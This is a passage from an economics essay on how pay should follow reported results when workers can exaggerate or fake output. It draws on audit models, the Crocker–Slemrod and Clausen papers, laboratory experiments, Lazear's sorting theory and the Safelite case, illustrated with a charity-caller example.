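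In one of their examples, work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal. Idling costs nothing and produces nothing of value, and only an inspection costing 1 can show whether the agent worked. If the principal always inspects, it pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection and has nothing left. Suppose instead that it inspects one time in ten, pays 10 if it finds good work and pays nothing if it doesn't inspect. On average, the agent still earns 1, but inspections now cost only 0.1, so the principal keeps 0.9. Inspecting one time in a thousand and paying 1,000 leaves it with 0.999.

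Saig and colleagues prove that no contract is optimal whenever the principal would have to pay for inspections to get the best result. In that case, the principal can always do better by inspecting less often and offering higher pay. They also show that an optimal contract exists under either of two restrictions.

If the principal cannot commit to an inspection rate, it will never inspect under the contract that pays 10, because an inspection would cost it 11 and not inspecting would cost nothing. For random inspection to be credible, the principal must spend the same whether or not it inspects. An agent who did the work must therefore receive less after an inspection than without one, and the difference must equal the cost of the inspection.

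The other restriction prevents an inspection from ever increasing the agent's pay. Both restrictions rule out enormous rewards for being inspected. In this example, they also eliminate the gain from random inspection and leave the principal with nothing. Saig and colleagues find other cases where random inspection still helps.

The charity's contract already meets the second restriction, because an audit can only reduce a caller's pay. The charity could also make its audits credible by deducting 1.5 from the bonus of every caller it audits. The deduction would offset the cost of auditing an honest claim, so the charity would have no reason to skip audits even if every caller told the truth. The callers would bear the cost instead, losing an average of 0.75 per real pledge.

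### Finding a good audit policy

In Saig and colleagues' model, it is also difficult to check agents who can cheat in overlapping ways. In their proof, each inspection can expose several kinds of bad behaviour, and the principal needs the cheapest set that covers them all. They show that even finding a contract within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes manageable if the agent has only a few possible actions, or if the closer inspection is statistically independent of the first signal and the principal wants the agent to take the most costly action.

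Ezra and colleagues study contracts in which the principal inspects actions directly. They can efficiently compute the best random scheme when each extra inspection adds less to the cost the more the principal already inspects. For a broader class of cost functions, no efficient method can always find the best scheme.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* has a more encouraging result for principals who can commit and whose agents differ only in how much they are entitled to claim. Under any audit policy, agents entitled to less than some cut-off lie, and those above it tell the truth. This makes a near-optimal policy easy to find, because with *m* possible claims the number of candidate policies grows only with *m*². Under the paper's main assumptions, letting the audit rates depend on the reports gives no advantage. If most agents qualify for the highest payment, letting everyone claim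 it can be cheaper than auditing enough to stop the lies.

A principal that doesn't know how many agents are tempted to lie can learn from experience. The same paper gives a method whose total loss relative to the best fixed policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the average loss shrinks at a similar rate when temptations vary smoothly across agents, but more slowly when groups of agents face exactly the same temptation.

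A charity with a fixed number of call-backs can sometimes use a simple rule. *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) considers a principal that gives a benefit to everyone who claims to be above some threshold and wants to minimise the most anyone could gain by lying. This principal should audit all suspicious claims above the threshold at the same rate. However, these methods generally assume that an audit always exposes a lie, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* leaves error-prone checks as an open problem.

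## How closely pay should follow reported results

A person either invents a pledge or doesn't, but sales staff who report revenue and chief executives who report profits can exaggerate by a little or a lot. The principal must therefore choose how much pay should rise with each reported unit. If a small exaggeration has a small enough downside for the person reporting, any rate above zero will lead to some exaggeration.

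### A linear example

Suppose an agent gets a salary *s* plus a share β of whatever output she reports. Her true output is θ*e*, where *e* is her effort and θ is what she produces per unit of effort. Effort costs her *e*²/2, and overstating her output by *m* costs her *km*²/2, so each extra unit of either costs more than the last. A small *k* means that faking is easy. She chooses *e* and *m* to maximise

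*s* + β(θ*e* + *m*) − *e*²/2 − *km*²/2

An extra unit of effort earns her βθ and costs her *e*, so she works until *e* = βθ. An extra unit of exaggeration earns her β and costs her *km*, so she overstates by *m* = β/*k*. Raising her share β increases both effort and exaggeration in proportion.

Total surplus is what the principal and the agent have between them, which is true output minus both costs. The money the principal pays for false output only moves from one to the other, so it drops out. The surplus is

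βθ² − β²θ²/2 − β²/(2*k*)

and it is greatest at β = θ²/(θ² + 1/*k*). With invented values of 2 for θ and 0.25 for *k*, the figures are:

| Share β | True output | Exaggeration | Cost of effort | Cost of exaggeration | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 3 | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

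If the agent couldn't exaggerate, the principal should pay her the full value of her output, and the surplus would be 2. When she can exaggerate, paying the full value of what she reports is no better than flat pay, because the costs of her effort and her exaggeration together equal the value of everything she produces. The best share of reported output to pay her is 0.5, and at that share half of the output she reports is false.

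Half of her reported output is false at every positive share, so the principal can't reduce the false percentage by lowering β. The true fraction is θ²/(θ² + 1/*k*), which is also the formula for the best share. In this example, then, the principal should set β equal to the fraction of reported output that is real.

The principal can work out that the agent adds 2 to her report and set the salary accordingly. If her best alternative is worth nothing, she will accept a salary of −1, which means she pays 1 for the job, and the principal will keep the whole surplus. The exaggeration does damage because she spends 0.5 on faking. The principal can't solve this by subtracting 2 from her report and paying full value for the rest, because she would then add 4.

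A principal who can't charge a fee should make pay less sensitive to reports. With a salary of zero and a share of 0.5, it would pay 2 for a true output of 2 and keep nothing. It does best with a share of 0.25, which leaves it with 0.5.

If exaggeration gets harder, pay can follow reports more closely. Doubling *k* to 0.5 raises the best share to two thirds and the surplus to 1.33. The agent exaggerates by 1.33 instead of 2, even though each false unit now earns her more. A more productive agent should also get a larger share. With *k* at its original 0.25, raising θ from 2 to 4 would raise the best share to 0.8. This creates a further problem when the principal can't observe productivity, because the best share depends on it.

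The analysis so far treats the cost of exaggeration as waste, like hours spent doctoring records. A fine isn't waste, because somebody receives it. Suppose all of *km*²/2 were an expected fine paid to the principal. The agent would make the same choices, but her lies would use up no resources. The best share would be 1, and the surplus would be 2, just as if she couldn't lie, even though half of her reported output would still be false. If half the cost is waste and half is a fine, the best share is two thirds.

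This argument for steep pay holds only if the principal collects the fines and the agents don't mind risk. A fine paid to a regulator is lost to both parties, though not to society. Other punishments may destroy value altogether, as when a dispute ends a working relationship that benefited both sides. MacLeod and Tan (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation*, note that employers can sometimes turn such a loss into a transfer by giving other workers what one worker forfeits. But the workers may then collude.

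### Why honest reports require flat pay

*The Economics of Earnings Manipulation and Managerial Compensation* (Crocker and Slemrod, 2006) studies a version of this problem in which pay can follow any curve and profit depends partly on luck. A manager chooses how hard to work, sees the firm's profit, and then reports a figure to the owner, who never sees her effort or the true profit. She receives a wage and a bonus that depends on the report, and she also holds a fixed stake in the firm, as large as she can afford. The owner and manager are both risk-neutral. As in the linear example, the cost of a lie starts at zero and rises faster and faster as the lie gets bigger. This cost includes any penalties the manager expects from the regulator.

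Suppose the bonus rises by 10 cents for each extra dollar of reported profit. The manager will keep adding false dollars until the next one costs her 10 cents. Since the first costs her almost nothing, she will always add some. Only a flat bonus keeps her completely honest, but it gives her no reason to work beyond what her stake in the firm provides, and if she has no stake, she won't work at all.

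The owner therefore does better to accept some lies. In the linear example, a share of 0.01 increases true output by 0.04, while the agent spends only 0.0002 on effort and 0.0002 on faking. A very small share wastes little effort because it provokes only small lies, which take little effort to tell. As the share grows, the effort spent on faking grows with its square, and eventually a further increase isn't worth it.

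Crocker and Slemrod also solve an example in which profit lies between 0 and 1. Under the best contract, the manager reports the lowest and highest possible profits truthfully and exaggerates most when true profit is about 0.37. The bonus has to rise with reported profit to reward effort, but extra effort barely changes the chance that profit exceeds a level near either extreme, so a steep bonus there would serve no purpose. Reports always rise with true profit, so a shareholder who understands the contract can work out true profit from the report. As in the linear example, the exaggeration wastes resources without deceiving anyone.

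If the manager could afford to buy the whole firm, she would need no bonus and have no reason to lie. A larger stake lets the owner tie her bonus less closely to reported profit, which reduces the lying. Shares are better than a bonus in this model because their value depends on true profit. If gullible investors valued the shares by reported profit instead, the owner would have to tie the bonus to it even less closely.

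The model assumes that pay can't depend on the truth, even after it comes out. Crocker and Slemrod defend this assumption with cases such as Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company that paid selected officers more than $50 million in bonuses after posting a profit for the first half of 2003. It later restated its earnings downwards and dismissed its chief executive. A dozen executives who weren't implicated agreed to return $8.6 million, and Nortel sued three former executives for another $10.4 million. Contracts that let a company reclaim bonuses based on false figures existed at the time, but companies almost never enforced them.

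The conclusion that the principal must tolerate lies depends on the marginal cost of lying starting at zero. The linear example changes if each false unit also carries a constant cost, on top of the rising cost. If the constant cost is 0.6, the agent reports honestly at any share up to 0.6. The principal's best share is then 0.6, which gives a surplus of 1.68 with no lies. If the constant cost is only 0.25, the best contract that keeps reports honest has a share of 0.25 and a surplus of 0.875. Raising the share to 0.5 makes the agent overstate by 1 but increases the surplus to 1.125. Keeping reports honest is best for the principal only when the constant cost is at least 0.5.

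So if even the first lie has some downside for the worker, an employer can tie pay to results without encouraging lies, though doing so is not necessarily best. An audit can create that downside if the fine is proportional to the overstatement, since even one false unit then carries an expected fine. The fixed penalty for an invented pledge works similarly, which is why the charity could pay a bonus without tempting its callers to invent pledges.

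### Deterring lies, tolerating them or using them

Other models lead to different advice. Clausen (2011), in *Moral Hazard with Counterfeit Signals*, finds that the principal should deter all fraud. Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, agrees in some cases but finds others where it should tolerate some. Povel and Strobl (2022), in *Lying to Speak the Truth*, describe a firm that gains when certain managers falsify their reports. These models differ in what a lie costs and what the principal knows:

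| Model | Advice to the principal | What a lie costs the agent | What the principal can base pay on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clausen | Deter all fraud | A known amount that doesn't rise with repeated attempts | Results that may be fake, with known odds of how each fake will look |
| Crocker and Slemrod | Tolerate some exaggeration | Almost nothing for a small lie, then more and more per unit | Reported profit |
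| Lauzier | Deter it if the cost per unit is constant; perhaps tolerate some if it rises | At least as much as the false profit added | Observed profit, which may be inflated |
| Povel and Strobl | Sometimes encourage it after hard work | An amount the principal chooses | The report and, later, the true cash flow |

In Clausen's model, the agent sees a result privately. If it is bad, he may be able to replace it with a counterfeit, though he can't fully control how convincing the counterfeit will look. For example, a website that sells advertising can generate fake clicks, but it doesn't know what the advertiser has already recorded about the supposed visitors.

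Clausen proposes that the principal work out what the agent would gain from cheating and pay him that amount for not cheating. Suppose the charity offers its callers a bonus of 14, so that a failed caller can expect to gain 2.8 by lying. If the charity pays 2.8 to every caller who admits a failure, and nothing extra to those it catches lying, no one gains by inventing a pledge. A real success is still worth 11.2 more than a failure, so callers have the same motive to succeed as before. But they no longer spend 1 per lie on making up pledges, and if the charity collects the penalties, it saves that amount.

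In Clausen's words, the principal is "lenient on bad signals that the agent could suppress, but does not." The principal should also pay less for good news that looks like the usual counterfeit, even when it is real. In his simplest example, hard work is equally likely to produce any of three results, while idling always produces the worst one. The agent can disguise the worst result as the middle one at no cost. Under the best contract that keeps the agent honest, the principal pays the same for those two results and rewards only the one that the agent can't fake. A genuine middle result proves that the agent worked hard, but the principal can't base pay on it because the agent could have faked it. Preventing fraud may therefore be expensive even in a market where no fraud is visible.

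The same approach fails in Crocker and Slemrod's setting. At a share of 0.5 in the linear example, the agent adds 2 false units at a cost of 0.5. Suppose the principal adds the 2 units for her and deducts 0.5 from her pay. Because she hasn't lied yet, her first lie still costs as little as before, and she adds another 2 units herself. Clausen says this is why fraud persists in models where each additional lie costs more than the last.

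Clausen's result also requires the principal to know how agents cheat and which of them can. If only one failed caller in twenty would lie, the charity would pay 2.8 to each of the twenty, 56 in total, to prevent a single lie that costs it 3.8 on average. The payments would also reduce the honest callers' motive to succeed. In that case, tolerating the lie may be better.

In Lauzier's model, an entrepreneur who needs outside finance can secretly borrow money after seeing the year's profit and put it into the business to make the profit look larger. If he can borrow any amount at the same interest rate, the best contract leaves him no reason to do this. For each true profit, the financier can calculate what the entrepreneur would end up with after inflating the figure and paying for the loan, then promise him that amount directly. His reward for working stays the same, and nobody wastes money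 on loans. The new contract doesn't tempt him to start inflating the profit again, because every false dollar costs him the same.

A rising interest rate changes this, even if every false dollar costs more than a dollar. Suppose that profit can be 0, 1 or 2, and that adding 1 to it costs the entrepreneur 2, while adding 2 costs him 6. To keep him completely honest, the financier can raise his pay by at most 2 at each step, or 4 in all, because he would inflate his profit by one step to get a larger raise. If the financier instead lets him turn a profit of 1 into 2, it can pay him 6 more for a profit of 2 than for a profit of 0, which gives him a stronger incentive to work. He wastes 2 whenever the true profit is 1, but if that happens only one year in fifty, the average waste is 0.04 a year.

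Lauzier concludes that tolerating lies is worthwhile when the extra effort is worth more than the expected waste. This doesn't require small lies to cost little, as they do in Crocker and Slemrod's model. His general theorem shows only that the best contract includes lies at some cost of lying, which may not be the cost a particular firm faces. The theorem assumes that hard work makes higher profits relatively more likely across the whole range of profits, and that the threat of manipulation reduces the effort an honest contract can produce.

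An older model has the same dividing line. In Lacker and Weinberg (1989), *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, one party is willing to bear risk and the other is risk-averse. The risk-averse party has an uncertain endowment and can falsify its size at a cost. For a broad class of costs, the best contract that leads to no falsification is flat over low outcomes, then rises with the outcome by less than one for one. Under a further mild restriction, it consists of straight segments. This contract gives the risk-averse party less insurance, so it isn't always the best overall. Clausen reports that it is if that party isn't too risk-averse or if the cost of lying doesn't rise too steeply. Even when the best contract includes falsification, there is none at the highest outcomes.

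In Povel and Strobl's model, managers lie for a different reason. A firm's accounting system produces an early report that is sometimes wrong, and the manager can turn a bad report into a good one at some personal sacrifice. The true cash flow becomes known later, and the board pays a bonus only if the report was good and the cash flow is high.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that hard work leads to a high cash flow 80% of the time and idling 20% of the time, and that the early report is right 80% of the time. After a bad report, a manager who has worked hard still has a 50% chance of a high cash flow, while one who has idled has a chance of about 6%. If a bonus of 10 requires both a good report and a high cash flow, and falsifying a bad report costs the manager 1, only the hard-working manager gains by falsifying it. A good report therefore becomes better evidence of hard work. If falsifying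 the report ruins one high cash flow in ten, the hard-working manager's chance of a bonus rises from 64% to about 78%, while the idle manager's stays at 16%.

The board can therefore get the same effort for less pay, but it loses some cash flow to manipulation and must compensate hard-working managers for what they spend on manipulating. Povel and Strobl find that the firm gains overall only if effort is moderately productive and manipulation does little damage. When effort is very productive, the board wants most managers to work hard, so manipulation would be common and expensive, and the best contract prevents it.

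This does not excuse the caller who invents a pledge. She knows the donor refused, so her lie adds an error instead of correcting one. Povel and Strobl's result also depends on a reliable later measure of the truth, and on a board that can deter the idle from lying without deterring the hard-working, to whom a lie is worth more. If the deterrent is too weak, everyone falsifies bad reports and the reports lose their value.

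### True reports about the wrong thing

A caller can harm the charity without lying. She might bully reluctant donors or stop thanking old ones. Suppose an hour of new calls brings in 10, an hour of thanking past donors saves 12 in donations that would otherwise lapse, and the charity counts only new pledges. If it pays any bonus for them, a caller who cares only about money will spend every hour on new calls, and the charity will lose 2 for each hour she could have spent thanking donors. Confirming every pledge with the donor won't reveal the problem. Under flat pay, she has no reason to prefer either task and may do what the charity asks.

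Economists call this the multitasking problem and usually trace it to a 1991 paper by Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom. As MacLeod and Tan summarise it, the best contract may have to reduce the reward for work the principal measures well, because that reward draws time away from work the principal measures badly. Their standard example is speed and quality. Anyone can see when a software project is finished, but it is much harder to tell whether the software is good.

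Both problems are reasons for weaker performance pay, but they need different remedies. Better audits make it safe to pay more for each reported pledge, though they don't encourage staff to thank donors. The charity would have to measure that work as well, or give a supervisor discretion to reward it. But if the bonus depends on a judgement that only the principal can make, the principal can save money by falsely claiming that the work was unsatisfactory.

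Some gaming falls between the two. MacLeod and Tan retell the story of Lincoln Electric, which paid its typists by the number of keys they struck. One typist spent her lunch break hitting the same key over and over. The counter on her typewriter was accurate, so checking the count would have found nothing wrong, and the company needed to look at what she had typed.

MacLeod and Tan work out when a contract can prevent this kind of wasted activity, assuming for the moment that both sides can prove what they have seen. The principal must be able to set pay so that real work raises the agent's expected reward by at least as much as any useless alternative does. One sufficient condition is that each useless activity sometimes leaves a trace that successful work never leaves, such as a page of identical letters, and that some other evidence distinguishes real success from failure. The principal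 can then deter the activity by punishing the trace heavily enough. But the model puts no limit on what agents can lose, and under limited liability, punishing a rare trace may not be enough to deter the activity.

The economists Corgnet, Martin, Ndodjang and Sutan treat faking as a multitasking problem, in which a worker can spend her time producing something valuable or only improving the measure. They credit Holmstrom and Milgrom, and George Baker's 1992 work, with making the connection. In the linear example, exaggeration costs money but doesn't reduce the time available for work. If exaggeration also takes time away from her real job, stronger performance pay can reduce true output as well as add waste.

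### Evidence from schools and companies

Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, looked for teachers or administrators in Chicago's public schools who had tampered with standardised tests. They developed an algorithm to find classrooms with both unexpected jumps in scores and suspicious patterns of answers across pupils. They estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4 to 5% of elementary school classrooms each year. The frequency of cheating seemed to respond strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

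These are statistical estimates, and the figure is a minimum because the algorithm would have missed cheating that left no unusual pattern. An altered answer sheet is a false report in the sense used here, so a supervised retest could expose it. But if a teacher drops history to make time for tested subjects, the scores are honest and a retest would confirm them.

Crocker and Slemrod review mixed evidence on whether performance pay is linked to misreporting by executives. One study found that accounting fraud becomes more likely as shares and options make up more of an executive's pay. Another found no link between bonus plans based on earnings and enforcement actions by the regulator. Even a clear link wouldn't show that companies had designed pay badly, because the best contract in Crocker and Slemrod's model allows some lying. Such data also don't show what the same executives would have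 done under flatter pay.

### Two laboratory experiments

In *On the Merit of Equal Pay*, Corgnet, Martin and colleagues (2019) could observe both real work and manipulation directly. In their first experiment, 224 students at an American university worked in groups of four for two ten-minute periods, adding up tables of 36 numbers without pen or calculator. The group earned 40 cents for each correct table and lost 20 cents for each mistake. Students could browse the internet instead of working.

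In half of the groups, each member got a quarter of what the group really earned. In the others, members shared the group's real earnings in proportion to their recorded performance. Half of the groups under each scheme also had a "boost" button, which added 40 cents to a student's recorded performance but froze her screen for 30 seconds. Under the proportional scheme, boosting gave her a larger share of the group's earnings. Under both schemes, it created no money and used up time in which she could have earned more for everyone.

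| When students could boost | Pay by recorded performance | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|
| Students who boosted in a given period | 92.9% | 33.3% |
| Working time lost to boosting | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Average exaggeration of performance | 170.6% | 15.5% |

Under performance pay, groups with the button produced 26.3% less than groups without it. Corgnet and colleagues attribute about half of this loss to frozen screens and the rest to weaker incentives, since an extra dollar of real work raised a student's pay by 58 cents instead of a dollar. Under equal shares, the button made no significant difference to output. Groups with equal shares produced 28.7% more than groups with performance pay when the button was available. Without the button, groups with performance pay produced slightly more, but the difference could easily have been chance.

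Skilled students boosted less, perhaps because they gave up more by stopping work. Students who scored as spiteful in an earlier test boosted more, and so did those who did well on a test of reflective thinking. Under performance pay, the reflective students produced more than others without the button but less with it. An employer that selects people for careful thinking may also be selecting people who are good at noticing when manipulation is profitable.

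In the second experiment, each group of four had a manager and three workers, and the experiment ran for five periods. Managers always received 40% of the group's real earnings. The workers either got 20% each or shared the remaining 60% as the manager decided. Workers could now choose how much to boost and how often. Managers could watch each worker's recorded performance, and at the end of each period they learned the group's true total, so they could tell when someone had exaggerated but not always who.

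Workers manipulated less, and more cautiously, when a manager was watching. When the manager decided their pay, 55% exaggerated in a given period, compared with 35.8% under equal shares. The time lost was 4.6% under one scheme and 3.1% under the other, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. About 68% of exaggerations amounted to two tables or fewer, compared with 27% in the first experiment. Only these small lies raised a worker's pay. Larger lies were more likely to be noticed, which apparently led people to tell small ones rather than none.

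Managers responded much as the linear example suggests. An extra dollar of real work raised pay by 58 cents when workers couldn't boost their reported results and by 39 cents when they could. But managers seldom paid everyone the same, and did so only slightly more often when workers could boost. Groups with this kind of discretionary pay earned $18.62 per period when boosting was impossible and $16.25 when it was possible.

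The comparison with equal shares is less clear than in the first experiment. Without the button, discretionary pay produced 14% more than equal shares, though the evidence is only suggestive. With the button, discretionary pay produced 8.6% less, which wasn't a statistically significant difference. So equal shares clearly raised output only in the first experiment, where nobody supervised the workers and boosting was worth more to them.

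Equal pay in these experiments also differed from flat pay, because a student in the first experiment who earned her group an extra dollar got 25 cents of it. No lie could increase the total the group shared. The experimenters knew that total exactly, which made it something like the manager's stake in Crocker and Slemrod's model. A fixed wage would have removed the motive to boost, but also the 25-cent reward for earning the group another dollar. The experimenters also assigned each group its pay scheme, so the most productive students couldn't turn down equal shares and look for better pay.

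## Who accepts flat pay

Outside a laboratory, people can turn down a pay scheme and work for someone else. The economist Edward Lazear built a theory around this choice in *Salaries and Piece Rates* (1986) to predict which firms would pay a salary and which would pay for output. One of his results is that people on salaries tend to be less productive than people on piece rates, and more alike.

*Personnel Economics* (Lazear and Shaw, 2007) describes two options for an employer that can't tell how much each worker produces. The employer can pay everyone the average of what they produce, or spend money measuring each person's output and pay accordingly. The best workers leave a firm that pays the average because they would earn more at one that measured their output.

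Henneberger, Sousa-Poza and Ziegler (2007), in *Performance Pay, Sorting, and Outsourcing*, present a simple model of this. A firm that measures output pays each worker what she produces minus the cost of measuring it. Other firms pay a salary, which competition makes equal to the average output of the people who take it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that workers produce anything from 0 to 20, with equal numbers at each level, and that measuring costs 4 per worker. If everyone took the salary, it would be 10. But anyone who produces more than 14 would earn more at a firm that measures output. Once those people leave, the rest produce 7 on average, so the salary drops to 7 and everyone who produces more than 11 leaves too. The salary stops falling at 4, when only workers who produce 8 or less remain.

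If measuring cost only 1, the salary would fall to 1 and only people who produce less than 2 would take it. If measuring cost 10, nobody would gain from being measured and everyone would take a salary of 10. Lazear and Shaw compare hedge funds with commercial banks. A trader's profits show up quickly, so a fund that paid all its traders the same would lose the best ones. A loan can take years to go bad, so banks tend to pay loan officers for their time.

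### What the argument assumes

Contracts can separate agents by productivity only if the agents know how productive they are. A caller who has never asked strangers for money may have no idea whether she will be good at it, and no contract can separate two callers who both expect to be average. They separate later, once they see their results. Lazear and Shaw count this as an advantage of paying for output, because people unsuited to a job learn that they should try something else.

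Flat pay drives productive agents away only if they also have better alternatives. A worker whose skills are useful only to her current employer has nowhere better to go, so flat pay won't drive her away. Lazear and Shaw therefore expect more performance pay where outside offers come close to what a worker is worth to her present firm. In Silicon Valley, for example, programming skills that once suited a single company became useful to many, and people changed jobs more often. When Lazear and Shaw tested the theory, they didn't find that highly paid people were more likely to leave firms where pay varied little from person to person. But their data didn't measure ability, and such firms may have lost their best people already.

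An employer that pays a salary can also hire people whose ability another employer has already measured. In Henneberger and colleagues' model, productive workers start on performance pay to prove themselves, and some then move to salaried firms, which pay them more because of their record. Those who gain most from working hard stay on performance pay. In Swiss data from 1998, young workers were more likely than older ones to receive performance pay, as the model predicts. But hiring this way works only if the record is accurate, and a caller who invented half her pledges at one charity could take an excellent record to the next.

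Finally, the performance measure has to track productivity. Lazear and Shaw point out that a bank that pays loan officers by the number of loans they make may see more defaults, some of them years later. It might also attract officers who are good at signing up people who won't repay.

### What a bonus saves in the running example

The productive agent in the running example succeeds 90% of the time and could get 14 elsewhere. The less productive agent succeeds 40% of the time and could get 7. Suppose an indifferent agent accepts. Flat pay of 7 then attracts only the less productive agent. Flat pay of 14 attracts both, but gives the less productive agent 7 more than she needs to accept.

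A bonus reduces this overpayment because the productive agent earns it more often. An extra unit of bonus is worth 0.9 to her, so the principal can cut the salary by 0.9 without losing her. The less productive agent loses the same 0.9 in salary but gains only 0.4 from the bonus, so she is 0.5 worse off. At the largest honest bonus, 10, the principal can pay a salary of 5. The contract is then worth 14 to the productive agent and 9 to the less productive one, who is overpaid by 2.

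If nobody could lie, a bonus of 14 and a salary of 1.4 would remove the overpayment. But at that bonus, a failed agent can expect to gain 2.8 by claiming success. The less productive agent fails six times as often, so lying brings her 1.68 per attempt and the productive agent 0.28. The principal can cut the salary by 0.28, to 1.12, but still overpays the less productive agent by 1.4.

| Contract | Worth to the productive agent | Worth to the less productive agent | Overpayment |
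|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pay of 7 | 7 (she refuses) | 7 | 0 |
| Flat pay of 14 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| Salary 5, bonus 10 | 14 | 9 | 2 |
| Salary 1.12, bonus 14, failed agents lie | 14 | 8.4 | 1.4 |
| Salary 1.4, bonus 14, if nobody could lie | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| Salary −7.93, bonus 23.33, failed agents lie | 14 | 7 | 0 |

Raising the bonus above the honest limit does much less to separate the agents. Only 0.3 of each extra unit depends on real success, which is also why the increase adds little to the motive to work. Each extra unit therefore cuts the overpayment by 0.15 instead of 0.5. To keep the less productive agent out, the principal would need a bonus above 23.3 instead of just above 14.

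The salary would then be about −7.9, so agents would have to pay for the job before they started. A liar who got caught would also lose the 20 penalty and the cost of faking, about 29 in all. Few callers could afford this. If the principal can't charge for the job, its best option is to pay no salary and a bonus of about 15.2, which still overpays the less productive agent by about 1.2.

Better audits help with selection as well as honesty. If the principal audited about 64% of claims instead of half, it could offer a bonus of 14 without encouraging false claims, and the overpayment would disappear. False alarms increase the overpayment because the productive agent loses more from them. If the principal wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at a bonus of 10, it has to raise the salary to 6.35 to keep her, which increases the overpayment from 2 to 2.75.

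### How small a bonus can be

The bonus has to be large here because the productive agent could earn twice as much elsewhere. In *Output-Based Pay*, Lazear (2003) studies a case where a tiny share of the results is enough. A pyjama manufacturer is thinking of selling lingerie, and a manager who knows the lingerie market offers to run the new line. She knows whether it will make money, but the manufacturer doesn't. She could earn the same wage elsewhere whatever the line's prospects.

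If the manufacturer pays her exactly that wage, she has no reason to turn down a bad project. If it adds even a very small share of the profits and losses, she accepts only when the line will be profitable. That small share is enough to get her to act on what she knows, though she would need a share close to 100% to work as hard as an owner. Lazear thinks this may help explain why executives' pay usually depends so little on profits.

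The running example gives the same result if both agents could earn 7 elsewhere. The principal could offer a salary of 6.35 and a bonus of 1. The productive agent would expect 7.25 and accept, while the less productive agent would expect 6.75 and refuse. The principal wouldn't need audits, because faking a success costs an agent 1, which is as much as the bonus.

So an employer needs a gameable bonus to select good workers mainly when other employers compete for them. A charity in a town with few other jobs could separate its callers with a small bonus and hardly any call-backs, but in a city full of sales firms it might need a bonus that it can't safely pay.

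### People who are good at gaming

Because both agents in the example lie equally well, gaming weakens Lazear's prediction but can't reverse it. Let *g* be an agent's expected gain from lying after a failure. The contract is worth *s* + *qb* + (1 − *q*)*g* to someone who succeeds with probability *q*. As long as a lie is worth less than a real success, a higher *q* makes the contract more attractive.

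But agents may differ in how much they mind lying. At a bonus of 14, the principal could cut the salary to 1.12 because it expected the productive agent to make some money from false claims. A productive agent who never lies would expect only 13.72, less than the 14 she could get elsewhere. A less productive agent who never lies would expect 6.72 and also refuse. The contract therefore attracts liars of both kinds and no honest agents. To attract honest agents as well, the principal has to raise the salary to 1.4 for everyone, including the liars.

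Agents may also differ in how easily they avoid getting caught. Suppose a less productive caller has learned which donors never answer the phone, and assigns her invented pledges to them. Her chance of being caught is 5% instead of 30%, and faking costs her nothing. With a salary of 5 and a bonus of 10, each lie brings her 8.5 on average, and the contract is worth 14.1 to her, slightly more than to an honest productive caller. The less productive caller could earn only 7 elsewhere, so the charity overpays her by more than it would with flat pay of 14.

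In a hundred calls, she gets 40 real pledges and invents 60. The charity catches three of the invented ones, so it credits her with 97 successes, against 90 for the honest productive caller. A manager who looked at these figures would conclude that the bonus had attracted the right person.

A skilled gamer values the bonus more than an honest productive agent does when

*g*/*b* > (*H* − *L*)/(1 − *L*)

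where *H* is the productive agent's chance of success and *L* is the gamer's. With chances of 0.9 and 0.4, the gamer has to keep more than about 83% of the bonus on an average lie. This can happen only if her catch probability is below one in six. The callers in the original example, who face a catch probability of 30%, could never reach that level however large the bonus was.

If the gamer has a 5% chance of being caught, he values the contract more than the honest productive caller does only when the bonus is above about 8.6. The productivity gap also matters. If the two callers succeeded 60% and 40% of the time, the gamer would need to keep only a third of the bonus to value the contract as highly. Gaming skill therefore harms selection most in jobs where honest results don't differ much.

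When the condition holds, Lazear's prediction can reverse. For example, one charity might pay a salary of 1.4 and a bonus of 14, while another pays a flat 14.5. Some less productive callers can invent pledges at no cost or risk, so the bonus contract is worth 15.4 to them. Honest productive callers value it at 14 and honest less productive callers at 7. The callers who invent pledges choose the bonus, and everyone else, including all the productive callers, chooses flat pay. The second charity would then have the better staff, though it could keep this up only if its callers raised enough to cover their pay.

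This can happen only if people who are good at gaming are often bad at the job. The evidence from Corgnet and colleagues' first experiment is mixed, since skilled students manipulated less but reflective students, who were also productive, manipulated more. If the best workers are also the best gamers, the condition is harder to meet, though these workers gain little from gaming because they seldom fail.

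### Windscreens and trees

The best-known test of Lazear's theory took place at Safelite, the largest installer of car glass in the United States. Fitting a windscreen usually took less than an hour, but when the company could first track individual installers, it found that they fitted only about 2.5 pieces of glass a day (Hall, Lazear and Madigan, 2000, *Performance Pay at Safelite Auto Glass (A)*). In 1994 and 1995, Safelite moved its installers from an hourly wage to payment per piece fitted. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, reports that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too.

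Henneberger and colleagues attribute about half of the gain to incentives and half to selection in their summary of Lazear's result. Lazear could separate the two because most installers worked under both schemes. The change in each installer's output shows the incentive effect, and the rest of the gain reflects changes in who worked there.

In a 1996 draft of the same paper, Lazear reported that productive installers became less likely to leave, relative to unproductive ones, after the change. The evidence for selection through recruitment was less direct. People hired under the new scheme fitted 3.00 pieces a day, while those hired earlier fitted 3.17 once they were on the same scheme. Lazear attributed the shortfall to inexperience, since installers' output rose steeply with time in the job, but he acknowledged that some of this rise probably came from weaker installers leaving. The raw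 figures are therefore compatible with Safelite having hired better people, but they don't establish it.

Safelite also guaranteed its installers about $11 an hour, so the less able ones could carry on much as before. In Lazear's model, if some workers rely on this guarantee while others earn more from piece rates, the new scheme attracts more able people without attracting less able ones, and average ability rises. Without the guarantee, a piece rate might attract people who couldn't have met the standard the firm demanded for an hourly wage, and average ability could fall.

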